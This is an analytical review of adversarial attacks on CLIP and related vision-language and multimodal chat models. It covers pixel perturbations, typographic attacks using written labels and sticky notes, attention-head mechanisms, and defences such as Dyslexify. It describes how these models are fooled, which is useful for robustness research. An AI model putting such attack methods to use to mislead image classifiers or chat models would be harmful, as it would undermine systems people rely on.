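Wang, Jia and colleagues go further and conclude that CLIP is more vulnerable to attack than models trained on ImageNet's labels. Their benchmark, RoZ, includes ten methods for computing small perturbations and the seven natural test sets on which OpenAI evaluated CLIP. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The natural shift column averages the seven sets, and the two attacks have a budget of 8/255.

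| Model | ImageNet | Natural shift | White-box attack | Query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 76.1 | 38.1 | 0.1 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9 | 47.5 | 0 | 30.5 |
| ResNet-101, supervised | 76.2 | 39.8 | 0 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-101, CLIP | 62.3 | 53.1 | 0 | 36.2 |
| ViT-B/32, supervised | 78.7 | 52.4 | 2.1 | 72.0 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63.4 | 53.9 | 0 | 41.0 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 84.2 | 58.8 | 0.7 | 75.5 |
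| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 66.9 | 62.3 | 0 | 42.8 |

CLIP has the higher average under natural shift in all four pairs, although it scores 14 to 17 points lower on ordinary ImageNet. In the two vision transformer (ViT) pairs, CLIP leads mainly on renditions and sketches, but the supervised ViTs score higher on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and both video sets.

Wang, Jia and colleagues describe their standard models as trained on ImageNet, but the supervised ViTs' 84.2% is higher than a ViT-B/16 usually reaches with ImageNet alone. These ViTs may have first been trained on a larger labelled dataset. If so, the lower half of the table compares two kinds of large-scale training and can't isolate the effect of learning from captions.

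The white-box column can't be used to rank the models, because every model is at or near zero. The 2.1% for the supervised ViT-B/32 was measured with an attack of only 12 steps, and a stronger attack might well reduce it to zero.

The benchmark's CIFAR-10 results show how misleading a weak attack can be. Three of the white-box methods left the supervised ViT-B/16 with about 91% accuracy, which alone would place it among the most robust classifiers ever built. DeepFool reduced the same model's accuracy to 0% with a median perturbation of less than one colour step, so the other three methods had missed errors well within the budget. The 91% probably reflects a fault in how those attacks ran on that model.

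The query-based attack, which uses only the model's scores, gives the claim its best support. The method in the table estimates the gradient by adding random noise patterns $u_i$ to the image and giving more weight to the patterns that raised the loss:

$$
\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(x+\sigma u_i,\,y)\,u_i
$$

where n is the number of noisy copies and σ sets the strength of the noise. CLIP does worse than its counterpart in every pair, and its lower starting accuracy doesn't explain all of the difference. The supervised models kept between 75% and 91% of their ordinary accuracy, while the CLIP models kept between 51% and 65%. But this attack also ran for only 12 steps on ImageNet, so the scores partly measure how quickly it makes progress on each model. They don't tell us where the models would end up against a patient attacker.

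On CIFAR-10, the ranking of the ResNets reverses. Under the same query-based attack, CLIP's ResNet-50 kept 17.7% accuracy and the supervised ResNet-50 kept 1.1%, while the ResNet-101s kept 33.9% and 3.0%, respectively. The supervised models here were ImageNet networks with a new linear classifier on top, which may have made them easier to attack. The supervised ViTs still beat CLIP's by more than 20 points. Since the better model depends on the dataset and the architecture, I would not draw a general rule about training on captions versus labels.

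Tests with perturbations computed on another network also don't show that CLIP is especially vulnerable. Wang, Jia and colleagues computed theirs on a surrogate, a supervised ResNet-152. Against the four methods they tried, CLIP's ResNet-101 scored between 54.5% and 56.7%, while the supervised ResNet-101 scored between 44.5% and 52.0%, although it scores 14 points higher on unaltered images. This comparison favours CLIP because the surrogate has nearly the same architecture and training data as the supervised target. Among the ViTs, the supervised models scored higher than CLIP's, but mostly because they were already more accurate on unaltered images. Against one of the methods, the supervised ViT-B/32 kept 97% of its ordinary accuracy and CLIP's kept 96%.

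The study's overall figure has the same problem. CLIP models averaged 11.8 points below their counterparts under synthetic shifts and attacks, but they were already almost 16 points behind on ordinary ImageNet images.

There is overwhelming evidence that white-box attacks defeat CLIP as completely as they defeat supervised classifiers, but mixed evidence that CLIP is more fragile than those classifiers. CLIP's advantage on renditions and sketches gives it no measurable protection against these attacks.

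CLIP's performance on random noise makes this less surprising. Ford and colleagues had argued that adversarial robustness depends on making few mistakes on noisy images, which the RoZ benchmark tests. Across five strengths of Gaussian noise, CLIP's ViT-B/16 averaged 39.5% accuracy and the supervised ViT-B/16 averaged 54.1%. CLIP kept 58% of its accuracy on clean images, while the supervised model kept 64%. CLIP also kept a smaller share in both ResNet pairs, and a slightly larger one only for ViT-B/32. The training that helped CLIP with sketches didn't make it unusually tolerant of noise, so on Ford and colleagues' account there was little reason to expect it to resist attacks.

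### What the perturbed images contain

Fort argued from his paraphrase test that if an altered image of an airplane matches "frog", "toad" and perhaps a long description of a frog, then the model really does associate the image with the broad concept of a frog, and the error isn't a quirk of one label.

This interpretation has some merit, but the geometry of the embedding space explains part of the result. Descriptions with similar meanings tend to have similar text embeddings, so an attack that turns the image embedding towards "frog" will usually turn it towards "toad" too. With ten classes, "toad" only has to score higher than nine unrelated alternatives. The test shows that the perturbation's effect on the image embedding isn't tied to one exact wording, but it doesn't show whether the pixels contain anything frog-like.

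In *Understanding CLIP Robustness*, Galindo and Faria started from random pixels with roughly the colours of a class and used gradient steps to maximise the probability that CLIP's ViT-B/32 assigned to that class. Earlier researchers had done this with adversarially trained classifiers and got images with recognisable eyes, fur and feathers. With CLIP, the result looked like noise, although the loss fell from 3.5 to 0.00003, which corresponds to a rise in the probability of the class from about 3% to 99.997%.

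They also blanked out a square in a photograph and used the same procedure to fill it in. An adversarially trained model can produce a plausible repair. CLIP's gradients added faint squiggles that people could hardly see, but in some cases these changed a wrong classification to the right one.

Galindo and Faria conclude that a model can be robust to natural shift without having robust features, as the account by Ilyas and colleagues would suggest. They base this on a visual inspection of images from a single CLIP model, which can't rule out that CLIP has some robust features.

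A second experiment by Galindo and Faria rules out one simple explanation for CLIP's vulnerability, that it relies on very fine detail. They added wave patterns to the images, one frequency at a time. CLIP withstood the finest patterns better than a ResNet-50 did, but it withstood broad, slowly varying ones worse. A classifier can apparently become less sensitive to fine detail and remain just as easy to attack.

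*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) compares how closely an attack aligns an image's embedding with the target against a measure of how much evidence of the target the image contains. Across six encoders, there was no consistent relation between the two. At a large budget, images attacked through four adversarially trained encoders scored 3.3 to 5.0 on the measure of evidence. Images attacked through SigLIP, a newer image-text model from Google, scored 0.08 to 0.35 at every budget, about as little as with undefended CLIP. Fort's phrase that the image "actually looks like the adversarial class" is therefore right about the model's output, but images attacked through undefended encoders seem to have almost no other resemblance to that class.

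### Newer encoders

Most white-box tests from 2025 and 2026 still use OpenAI's models from 2021, usually as the undefended baseline for a new defence. For example, *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) evaluates several CLIP architectures at 1/255 and again finds limited robustness in the standard model.

The old encoders still matter because newer systems use them. LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal chat model, receives its images through a CLIP encoder. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested a version with OpenAI's ordinary encoder, which answered 71.5% of questions about images correctly, but only 0.3% after perturbations of up to 4/255. Xia and colleagues attacked the undefended chat model through its image embeddings and reduced its accuracy on a captioning task from 92% to between 1% and 3%.

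The evidence on encoders that have replaced CLIP is less direct. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 models and ranked SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, best overall. But its "adversarial" images were ImageNet-A photographs, pictures with misleading text and generated scenes such as animals in fog. None of the tests used gradients to perturb pixels, so the ranking is closer to a measure of robustness to natural shift.

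Xia and colleagues used a different method to study how stable SigLIP 2 is under small changes. They averaged an encoder's embeddings over many noisy copies of an image, which let them prove that no perturbation smaller than a certain radius can reduce the similarity with the original embedding to below 0.5. They measured perturbations by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Without further protection, the guaranteed radius averaged 0.118 for CLIP, 0.130 for SigLIP 2 and 0.068 for EVA-CLIP, another CLIP-style model. Changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1, about fifty times CLIP's radius.

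A small guaranteed radius doesn't prove that an error lies just outside it, because the guarantee is only a lower bound. SigLIP 2 could in principle be much harder to attack than its radius suggests. But its radius is only about a tenth larger than CLIP's, which gives no sign that the newer training method has solved the problem.

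## From March 2021: written words override the picture

The attacks in the previous section change pixels by amounts too small to see, and computing them takes the model's weights or many queries. Two months after CLIP's release, researchers at OpenAI fooled it by writing "iPod" on a piece of paper with a pen and sticking it to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP had classified the bare apple correctly, but it classified the labelled one as an iPod with near certainty. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) named this a typographic attack, in which someone places misleading but readable text in an image or a scene and the model classifies it by the text.

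Small pixel changes make both CLIP and supervised classifiers misclassify images. Written words in an image have little effect on supervised classifiers, so CLIP's vulnerability to them seems to be a by-product of learning from captions.

### Neurons that respond to a thing, its drawing and its name

A neuron is one of the numbers that a network computes while turning pixels into an embedding, and it "fires" when that number is high. Goh and colleagues collected the images that made each neuron fire most strongly, mainly in a mid-sized CLIP model called RN50x4. One neuron fired for photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, for comic drawings of the character, and for a picture of the written word "spider". The researchers call such neurons multimodal. For comparison, they show a face-detecting neuron from an older image classifier, which fired for photographs of faces but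 hardly at all for drawings of faces or for text.

The term recalls a neuroscience finding reported in 2005. Some neurons in the human brain responded to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or her written name.

The loss favors neurons like this in the image encoder. A film still of Spider-Man, a comic panel and a book cover with his name on it will often have similar captions, so the encoder has to give them similar embeddings. But matching images with captions doesn't seem to be essential, since Goh and colleagues found much the same neurons in an earlier version of CLIP that had learned to generate text instead.

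CLIP connects some written words in images with their meanings. When Goh and colleagues gave it pictures of single words, the embedding of "Xbox" lay close to those of "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation". A neuron for positive messages fired for "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". They found no word in a non-Latin script that the model connected with its meaning, although it could tell Arabic writing from Chinese.

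In announcing the research, OpenAI linked this abstraction to CLIP's results on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and added that it "may be a double-edged sword". If a drawing and a photograph of a banana fire the same neuron, CLIP can recognise the drawing without the usual colour and texture. Goh and colleagues found a neuron for yellow that also fires for the written words "banana" and "lemon". A word written on a photograph of something else can therefore push the embedding towards the wrong class.

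This explanation of the attacks is convincing because the researchers used it to choose words that fooled the model. One neuron fired for both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and writing "$$$" across a picture of a dog made the model answer "piggy bank". The explanation is only plausible for CLIP's success with sketches, because showing that a neuron fires for drawings doesn't establish how much accuracy on drawings depends on that neuron.

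### How often the first attacks worked

In a larger test, Goh and colleagues wrote the same text at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the model's top answer changed to the target class, so images that already had that answer didn't count. Before the attack, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

| Text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success |
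|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The words don't have to name the class. "Meow" produced the answer "Siamese cat" for nearly half of the images.

These rates are for words that the researchers selected because they worked. They found some by looking for neurons that respond strongly to particular text, and others by trying short ImageNet class names. The 95.4% is therefore the rate for a well-chosen word, and a word picked at random will usually succeed less often. The researchers also used a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels, rather than a zero-shot classifier.

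### Is a label an adversarial example?

Goh and colleagues treat the label as a typographic attack and compare it with the adversarial patch, a printed sticker with an optimised pattern. They consider typographic attacks weaker because they work only on models with multimodal neurons, but stronger because they take no computation and are "available to any adversary – including six year olds".

They also point to a similar effect in people. In the Stroop test, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they are slower and less accurate when the word names a different colour. CLIP can't spend more time on a harder picture, and it made a very large number of mistakes on images of this kind.

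Stanislav Fort, who had published the first pixel attacks on CLIP, disagreed within days. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), he accepts that a sticker usually changes the answer but reserves the term "traditional adversarial attack" for small changes to the pixels. The dispute is partly about words, because the definition of an adversarial perturbation doesn't specify which changes the attacker may make. A label on an apple qualifies if any change to a tenth of the image is allowed.

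Rohin Shah, who wrote about both papers in his *Alignment Newsletter*, objected that the picture shows an apple with a piece of paper that says "iPod", and no ImageNet class describes that. CLIP may "know" what is in the picture and still have to pick one of two incomplete descriptions. Shah therefore advised against saying that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod.

Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the labelled apple has a similarity of 0.25 with "a photo of an apple" and 0.27 with "a photo of an iPod". At CLIP's scale of 100, it answers "iPod" with 88% confidence. Now add a third description, "an apple with a note that says iPod", with a similarity of 0.31:

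$$
P(\text{apple with note}) = \frac{e^{31}}{e^{31}+e^{27}+e^{25}} \approx 0.98
$$

The image embedding is the same in both cases. Only the list of possible answers has changed.

In the comments, Gwern Branwen pointed Shah to demonstrations in which better prompts greatly reduced the effect, and Shah took these as confirmation. The demonstrations were informal, but later work on defences provides figures. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method that adds a learned token to the class descriptions and leaves the image encoder unchanged. It raised the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-L from 50.6% to 82.8% on one set of photographs with misleading notes, and by 8 and 10 percentage points on two others. Since the image embeddings were the same before and after, they must have contained enough information to identify many of the objects.

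The prompt's wording has to suit the problem, however. Wang, Jia and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that improve ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but the prompts they found gave no protection against written words. With CLIP's ResNet-50, the share of images assigned the class written on them rose from 40.4% to 44.9%.

Shah's point about what the embedding contains therefore holds up well. But the attack can still do harm, because a program that sorts pictures by their top class will put the apple with the iPods.

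### Stickers against pixels

Fort also asked whether written words or invisible perturbations influence CLIP more. He wrote the ten CIFAR-10 class names on paper, photographed or scanned them, and pasted the resulting images onto the test pictures. With the correct name on every picture, CLIP's accuracy on the 10,000 test images rose from 87.37% to 100%. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, so a legible word must cover a good part of each, but the result still shows how reliably CLIP recognizes written words.

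In Fort's examples, writing a picture's own name on it did not make it harder to attack. Small pixel changes still moved the model's answer to a class he chose, whether the sticker was right or wrong. When he then put a new sticker on the perturbed picture, the model again answered with the written word. Another perturbation changed the answer again, and as he kept alternating the two, the latest change usually determined the answer.

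The attack's success depended on which pixels Fort could change. In one example, CLIP classified a picture of a bird with a "deer" sticker as an automobile with 98% confidence when he could change every pixel, and with 96% when he could change only the pixels outside the sticker. When he could change only the sticker, the attack often failed at the same budget. Fort suggests that this may be because the sticker is small. He also cut out a sticker that he had perturbed towards "automobile" and pasted it onto new pictures. CLIP mostly named the object in the picture rather than the word on the sticker or "automobile".

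As in his first post, Fort doesn't state a fixed budget or a success rate for the pixel attacks, so we can't tell from the experiments how much harder a sticker makes these attacks. They do show that a model can have near-perfect accuracy on a task and still make errors on images very close to the test images.

### Random words on every ImageNet image

Goh and colleagues had picked effective words. For the RoZ benchmark, Wang, Jia and colleagues instead wrote the name of a randomly chosen wrong class on every image in the ImageNet validation set and the CIFAR-10 test set. The word appears at eight positions in the resulting ImageNet-T and at four in CIFAR-10-T. The table gives percentages, and "written class" is the share of images for which the model chose the class named in the text.

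| Model | ImageNet-T accuracy | ImageNet-T written class | CIFAR-10-T accuracy | CIFAR-10-T written class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 68.7 | 0.03 | 13.9 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 22.6 | 40.4 | 0.2 | 99.4 |
| ResNet-101, supervised | 69.7 | 0.03 | 27.0 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-101, CLIP | 25.3 | 37.8 | 1.6 | 98.0 |
| ViT-B/32, supervised | 75.0 | 0.02 | 65.1 | 3.7 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 45.1 | 13.1 | 17.1 | 77.5 |
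| ViT-B/16, supervised | 80.1 | 0.02 | 67.4 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 45.6 | 25.1 | 9.5 | 89.8 |

On ImageNet-T, the supervised models lose 4 to 7 points relative to ordinary ImageNet, and the CLIP models lose 18 to 37. The CLIP model loses much more in all four pairs, which is not the case under white-box pixel attacks.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the meaning of the written word caused a model's mistakes. In the CIFAR-10 columns, the supervised ResNet-50 drops to 13.9%, little better than guessing among ten classes, but it chose the written class for only 8.2% of the images. If its mistakes had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, that figure would have been 9.6%. The letters harmed this model by covering the object, and their meaning played no part. CLIP's ResNet-50, by contrast, chose the written class for 99.4% of the images.

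A random class name is also a much weaker attack than a well-chosen word. On RN50x4, random names succeeded for 44.2% of the ImageNet images, while Goh and colleagues got 95.4% with "trash". The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one comes from a fitted classifier and the other from a zero-shot one.

### Photographs of real notes

Digital text pasted eight times over a picture only crudely imitates a note in a room. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, with each object next to a sticky note that had an unrelated word or phrase handwritten on it. Nine people took the photographs with different phones, indoors and outdoors. The set covers 660 kinds of objects and 206 words or phrases, including some relevant to self-driving cars, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

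The researchers made two edited versions of each photograph. In the first, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note and left the rest of the scene unchanged. In the second, they put the word back in a standard computer font. Any difference in accuracy between the blank and the written note must come from the writing.

In the test, a model compares the image with descriptions of the object, such as a clock, and of the written word, such as "taxi", and picks the closer match. Random guessing would score 50%, and most models score above 97% when the notes are blank.

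Across 99 image-text models, handwriting reduced accuracy by an average of 26 points, and the computer font by 36. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336, the model behind CLIP's best-known results on natural shift, fell from 99.22% to 33.85%, well below chance. It labeled about two out of three photographs according to the note rather than the object.

The average drop understates the problem for capable models. Thirteen of the 99 models were trained on very small collections, and the writing changed their accuracy by less than two points in either direction, probably because they can't read. The weakest of them got only about 73% right with blank notes. Without these 13 models, the average drop is about 30 points.

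The pairs also allow a check on tests that use synthetic text, which are easier to run. Among models that scored above 90% with blank notes, handwriting misled a typical model on 359 photographs. The computer font misled it on 341 of those, and on another 154 where the handwriting had failed. Synthetic text is thus a reasonable substitute for real notes, though a somewhat stronger attack, which supports the use of sets like ImageNet-T. Larger handwritten notes did more harm than smaller ones. All the words are English, so the results may not apply to other languages.

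### Why some models are less affected

The models in SCAM differ in training data, architecture and size, often in all three. Westerhoff and colleagues draw conclusions about each, but have better evidence for some conclusions than for others.

Data filtering has the clearest effect. OpenCLIP includes several ViT-B/16 models that each processed about a billion training examples from CommonPool, a public collection of captioned web images, with different rules for which pairs to keep. The model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 88.7% on the handwritten notes. Keeping only captions that overlapped with ImageNet's class names gave 91.8%. Keeping only pairs with high image-text similarity, as measured by OpenAI's ViT-L/14, gave 71.2%.

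A likely reason for this last result is that CLIP gives a high match score to pictures that have their own captions written in them. The filter therefore keeps such pictures, which gives the next model more opportunity to learn that written words predict captions. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that filtering with CLIP passes its weakness on to the next model. The LAION collections used the same kind of filter.

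But the models trained on LAION can't be compared directly with those trained on CommonPool. A ViT-B/16 trained on two billion LAION pairs scored 69.2%, almost 20 points below the unfiltered CommonPool model, but it also saw 34 times as many examples during training. Longer training probably makes a model better at reading text in images. Models trained on DataComp, a filtered version of CommonPool, show a similar pattern. One that saw about a billion examples scored 80.1%, and one that saw 13 billion from a larger pool scored 68.4%. The CommonPool models may therefore appear more robust partly because they are worse at reading.

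The effect of patch size is harder to isolate, but smaller patches usually increase the weakness. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, and a word covers four times as many 16-pixel patches as 32-pixel ones. Westerhoff and colleagues compare six models trained on LAION and find that smaller patches generally go with lower accuracy. However, most of these models also differ in size, and the largest, with 14-pixel patches, ranks second in accuracy. The full results allow a better comparison, with six pairs of ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 models trained on the same data. The model with smaller patches did worse in five pairs, by between 5 and 21 points, and about 5 points better in the pair trained on LAION-400M.

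Across all the models, Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of parameters and the accuracy lost. OpenAI's own models did worse than others at every size.

SigLIP does much better. Eleven SigLIP models trained on Google's WebLI data scored between 81% and 90% with the handwritten notes and above 99% with blank ones, so weak object recognition can't explain the errors. SigLIP's loss evaluates each image-caption pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch, but the training data is different too. Westerhoff and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with models trained on one shared dataset, where SigLIP versions averaged 75.8% and CLIP versions 69.0%. They had only two pairs to compare, and the gap was one point for the smaller models and twelve for the larger ones, which is too little evidence to attribute SigLIP's advantage to its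 loss.

### Chat models with the same eyes

Multimodal chat models receive images through encoders like these, so they might have the same problem. Westerhoff and colleagues showed about eleven of these models the same photographs and asked them to choose between the object and the written word. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026.

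| Chat model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The LLaVA models are the most informative because they all use OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336 as their encoder. That encoder alone chose the right answer for 33.9% of the photographs, while LLaVA with a 34-billion-parameter language model did so for 84.9%. This supports Shah's view that the encoder's output contains the object as well as the word. LLaVA has an advantage over zero-shot CLIP, since it receives separate information about each patch rather than one embedding for the whole picture.

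Larger language models tend to do better, but the 90-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA, and Gemma 3 12B did worse than its 4B version. Adding the warning "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." to the question left the results largely unchanged.

In one small experiment, a better encoder didn't help either. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with an encoder that scores 74.8% on the handwritten notes by itself, more than twice the score of OpenAI's encoder. The new chat model scored 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for the original. Part of the drop was a general loss of quality, since accuracy with blank notes also fell, from 97.2% to 89.7%. They tried only one small language model and didn't tune the training, so a more careful replacement might still work.

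### The attention heads that carry text

Goh and colleagues had found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words. Hufe and colleagues studied how information about written words moves through CLIP's vision transformers, which represent each image patch as a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, the class token, doesn't correspond to any patch. It collects information from the other tokens layer by layer, and the model computes the image embedding from its final state.

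Attention heads do the collecting. A head gives each token t a weight $A_t$, with all weights adding up to 1, extracts some information $v_t$ from each token, and adds the weighted sum to the class token:

$$
o = \sum_t A_t\, v_t
$$

To find out where the network processes written words, Hufe and colleagues wrote wrong class names on ImageNet pictures and fitted two linear classifiers to the class token after every layer. One predicted the object and the other predicted the written word. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was hard to recover in the first half of the network and then appeared abruptly. After the last layer, the classifier identified the word more than 99% of the time.

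They then measured how much attention each head pays to text. They printed words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and computed the share of the class token's attention to patches that went to the printed ones:

$$
T = \frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}} A_t}{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{all patches}} A_t}
$$

Most heads showed no preference for the text. A few had very high scores, all in the second half of the network. The word became readable in the class token only after the layers with these heads.

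A head can attend to text without causing the errors, so Hufe and colleagues tested whether changing these heads' attention changed the model's answers. They fixed the weight that these heads give to the class token itself at a value α and scaled the weights of all patches to add up to 1 − α. Raising α let less information flow from the patches through these heads and reduced the written words' influence on the answer, while lowering α increased that influence. This is good evidence that the heads transmit the attack.

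If words reach the embedding through a few specialised heads, then recognising objects and reading labels are partly separate processes that meet late in the network. A model could therefore lose much of its ability to read labels and still recognise objects.

### Switching off the reading

Dyslexify, Hufe and colleagues' proposed repair, does this without any training. It ranks the heads by their text score and goes down the list, blocking each head's contribution to the class token. A head stays blocked if accuracy on pictures with misleading text improves. The procedure stops once accuracy on ordinary pictures has dropped by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement. It blocked 8 of 144 heads in the smallest of five OpenCLIP models and 26 of 576 in the largest.

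On ImageNet-100, a 100-class test, accuracy on pictures with wrong class names rose by 17 to 22 points. In the ViT-H model it rose from 54.1% to 75.3%. Accuracy on the unaltered pictures changed by less than one point in every model. On photographs of real notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points.

Dyslexify also worked on a CLIP-based medical model for skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, a misleading word reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4% without harming results on clean images.

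Dyslexify's main drawback is that it makes models worse at reading. The repaired models lost between 8 and 30 points on a test of word recognition, so they are a poor choice for anything that involves signs, packaging or documents. Hufe and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, using a standard text detector to find the writing and blurring it before the picture reached CLIP. This beat Dyslexify in all five models on ImageNet-100 with misleading text, and it barely affected ordinary accuracy. However, it adds a step for every image, while Dyslexify changes the model once.

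No one tested the repair against an attacker who knows about it, either. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test isn't feasible because written text has no gradient to follow. But an attacker doesn't need gradients and can try different words, fonts, sizes and positions until one works, much as Goh and colleagues did in 2021.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, improve the search for text heads. A head may look at a word without passing on anything about it, so attention alone can mislead. Their method picks a random direction u in the space of the head's outputs and asks which patches increase the output in that direction. Let $V_j$ be the part of patch j's contribution that lies along u, and F the weighted average of these over all tokens. The weights come from a softmax over attention scores $s_j$,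 and differentiating gives

$$
\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)
$$

The derivative is positive if patch j has more of the feature than the head's current average. It is large only if the head also attends to that patch. The method averages the positive values separately over patches with text and patches without, then divides the text average by the sum of the two. A head counts as a text head if it scores well above the others in its layer over many random directions. The search needs 1,280 images without class labels and takes less than a minute for each of the five models.

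The table shows accuracy averaged over five CLIP models. The first three columns are sets of photographs with sticky notes, and the last is ordinary ImageNet-100. Hufe and colleagues obtained the Dyslexify figures with their full training set.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 81.2% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
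| Dyslexify | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 81.0% |

The newer method has the best average on all three sets, although Dyslexify scores best for the ViT-L model on two of them. The sets are small (1,000, 180 and 110 photographs), so a difference of two or three points on PAINT means little.

A second paper by the same team, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), shows more clearly what the heads do. It breaks each head's output into many simple features and looks at the images that activate each one. Some features respond to images that look alike, such as Siamese cats, while others respond to images that share only similar lettering. Most of the features in a given head tend to be of one kind, which fits the idea that the network processes written words and visual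 appearance in separate parts.

The earlier repairs block the text heads for every picture, even if it contains no text. The second paper adds a switch. It first measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the strength φ of each head's output on pictures without text, and then blocks the head only if

$$
\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma} > \theta
$$

for a chosen threshold θ. Blocking the heads permanently improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and cost up to 1% on clean images. With the switch, the cost on clean images was close to zero. The switch can't tell a misleading note from a useful sign, however, since both make the text heads respond strongly.

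These repairs work less well in chat models. Dyslexify protects only the class token, while models like LLaVA also receive the patch tokens, which still contain the text. In their first paper, Liu and colleagues therefore removed the text heads' output from all tokens in the encoders of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. On questions about objects in pictures with distracting text, Qwen3-VL 8B improved from 70.1% to 71.7% and Gemma 3 4B from 44.4% to 46.1%, while InternVL3.5 14B stayed at 53.1%. The same approach had raised zero-shot CLIP's accuracy by around 20 points. Either the text reaches the language model by other routes, or most of the remaining errors have little to do with these heads.

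## From 2022: where the robustness to natural shift comes from

Learning from captions seems to be why written words mislead CLIP, and it could also be why CLIP recognises sketches. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* left the cause of the sketch recognition open, because the dataset's size, its variety and zero-shot use could also explain it. Another possible cause was CLIP's contrastive loss, which matches each image in a batch with its own caption.

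Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* by comparing the effective robustness of different models. Training set size was the easiest cause to rule out, since the models Taori and colleagues studied had stayed on the same trend line when trained on less data.

### The same images with and without captions

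To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images that had both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they traced 463,622 of its training images back to the site and collected the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. For 94% of the images, this text included the name of the class. They trained one ResNet-50 on this dataset, ImageNet-Captions, using the captions and CLIP's loss, and another on the same images using the class labels.

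On most of the shifted test sets, the two kinds of model followed the same trend line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Half a million Flickr captions may be too few to teach a model much about language, and the captioned model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the training with OpenAI's pretrained text encoder, which had learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

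They also ran the opposite test on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr images that does produce robust CLIP models. They started with a network trained on the images alone to match differently altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images whose caption matched exactly one class, and trained the network on them as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

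These experiments are also evidence against zero-shot classification as the cause. The YFCC classifier had a fixed list of classes and was robust, while the captioned ImageNet model classified images from written descriptions and was not. The experiments don't rule out that avoiding ImageNet's training images helps, because switching to another dataset also removes those images.

The contrastive loss did not explain the robustness either. Three other contrastive methods, applied to ImageNet, gave little or no effective robustness. Changing the wording of the class descriptions raised measured effective robustness, but only by making the model worse. A classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy under shift, so mixing any model's answers with random guesses moves it closer to perfect "robustness". The gains from different wordings were no larger than those from such mixing.

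Fang and colleagues conclude that nearly all of CLIP's robustness comes from its training distribution, the kinds of images it learned from. They call this distribution "more diverse", but they compared whole datasets and didn't vary diversity by itself.

### Mixing web sources

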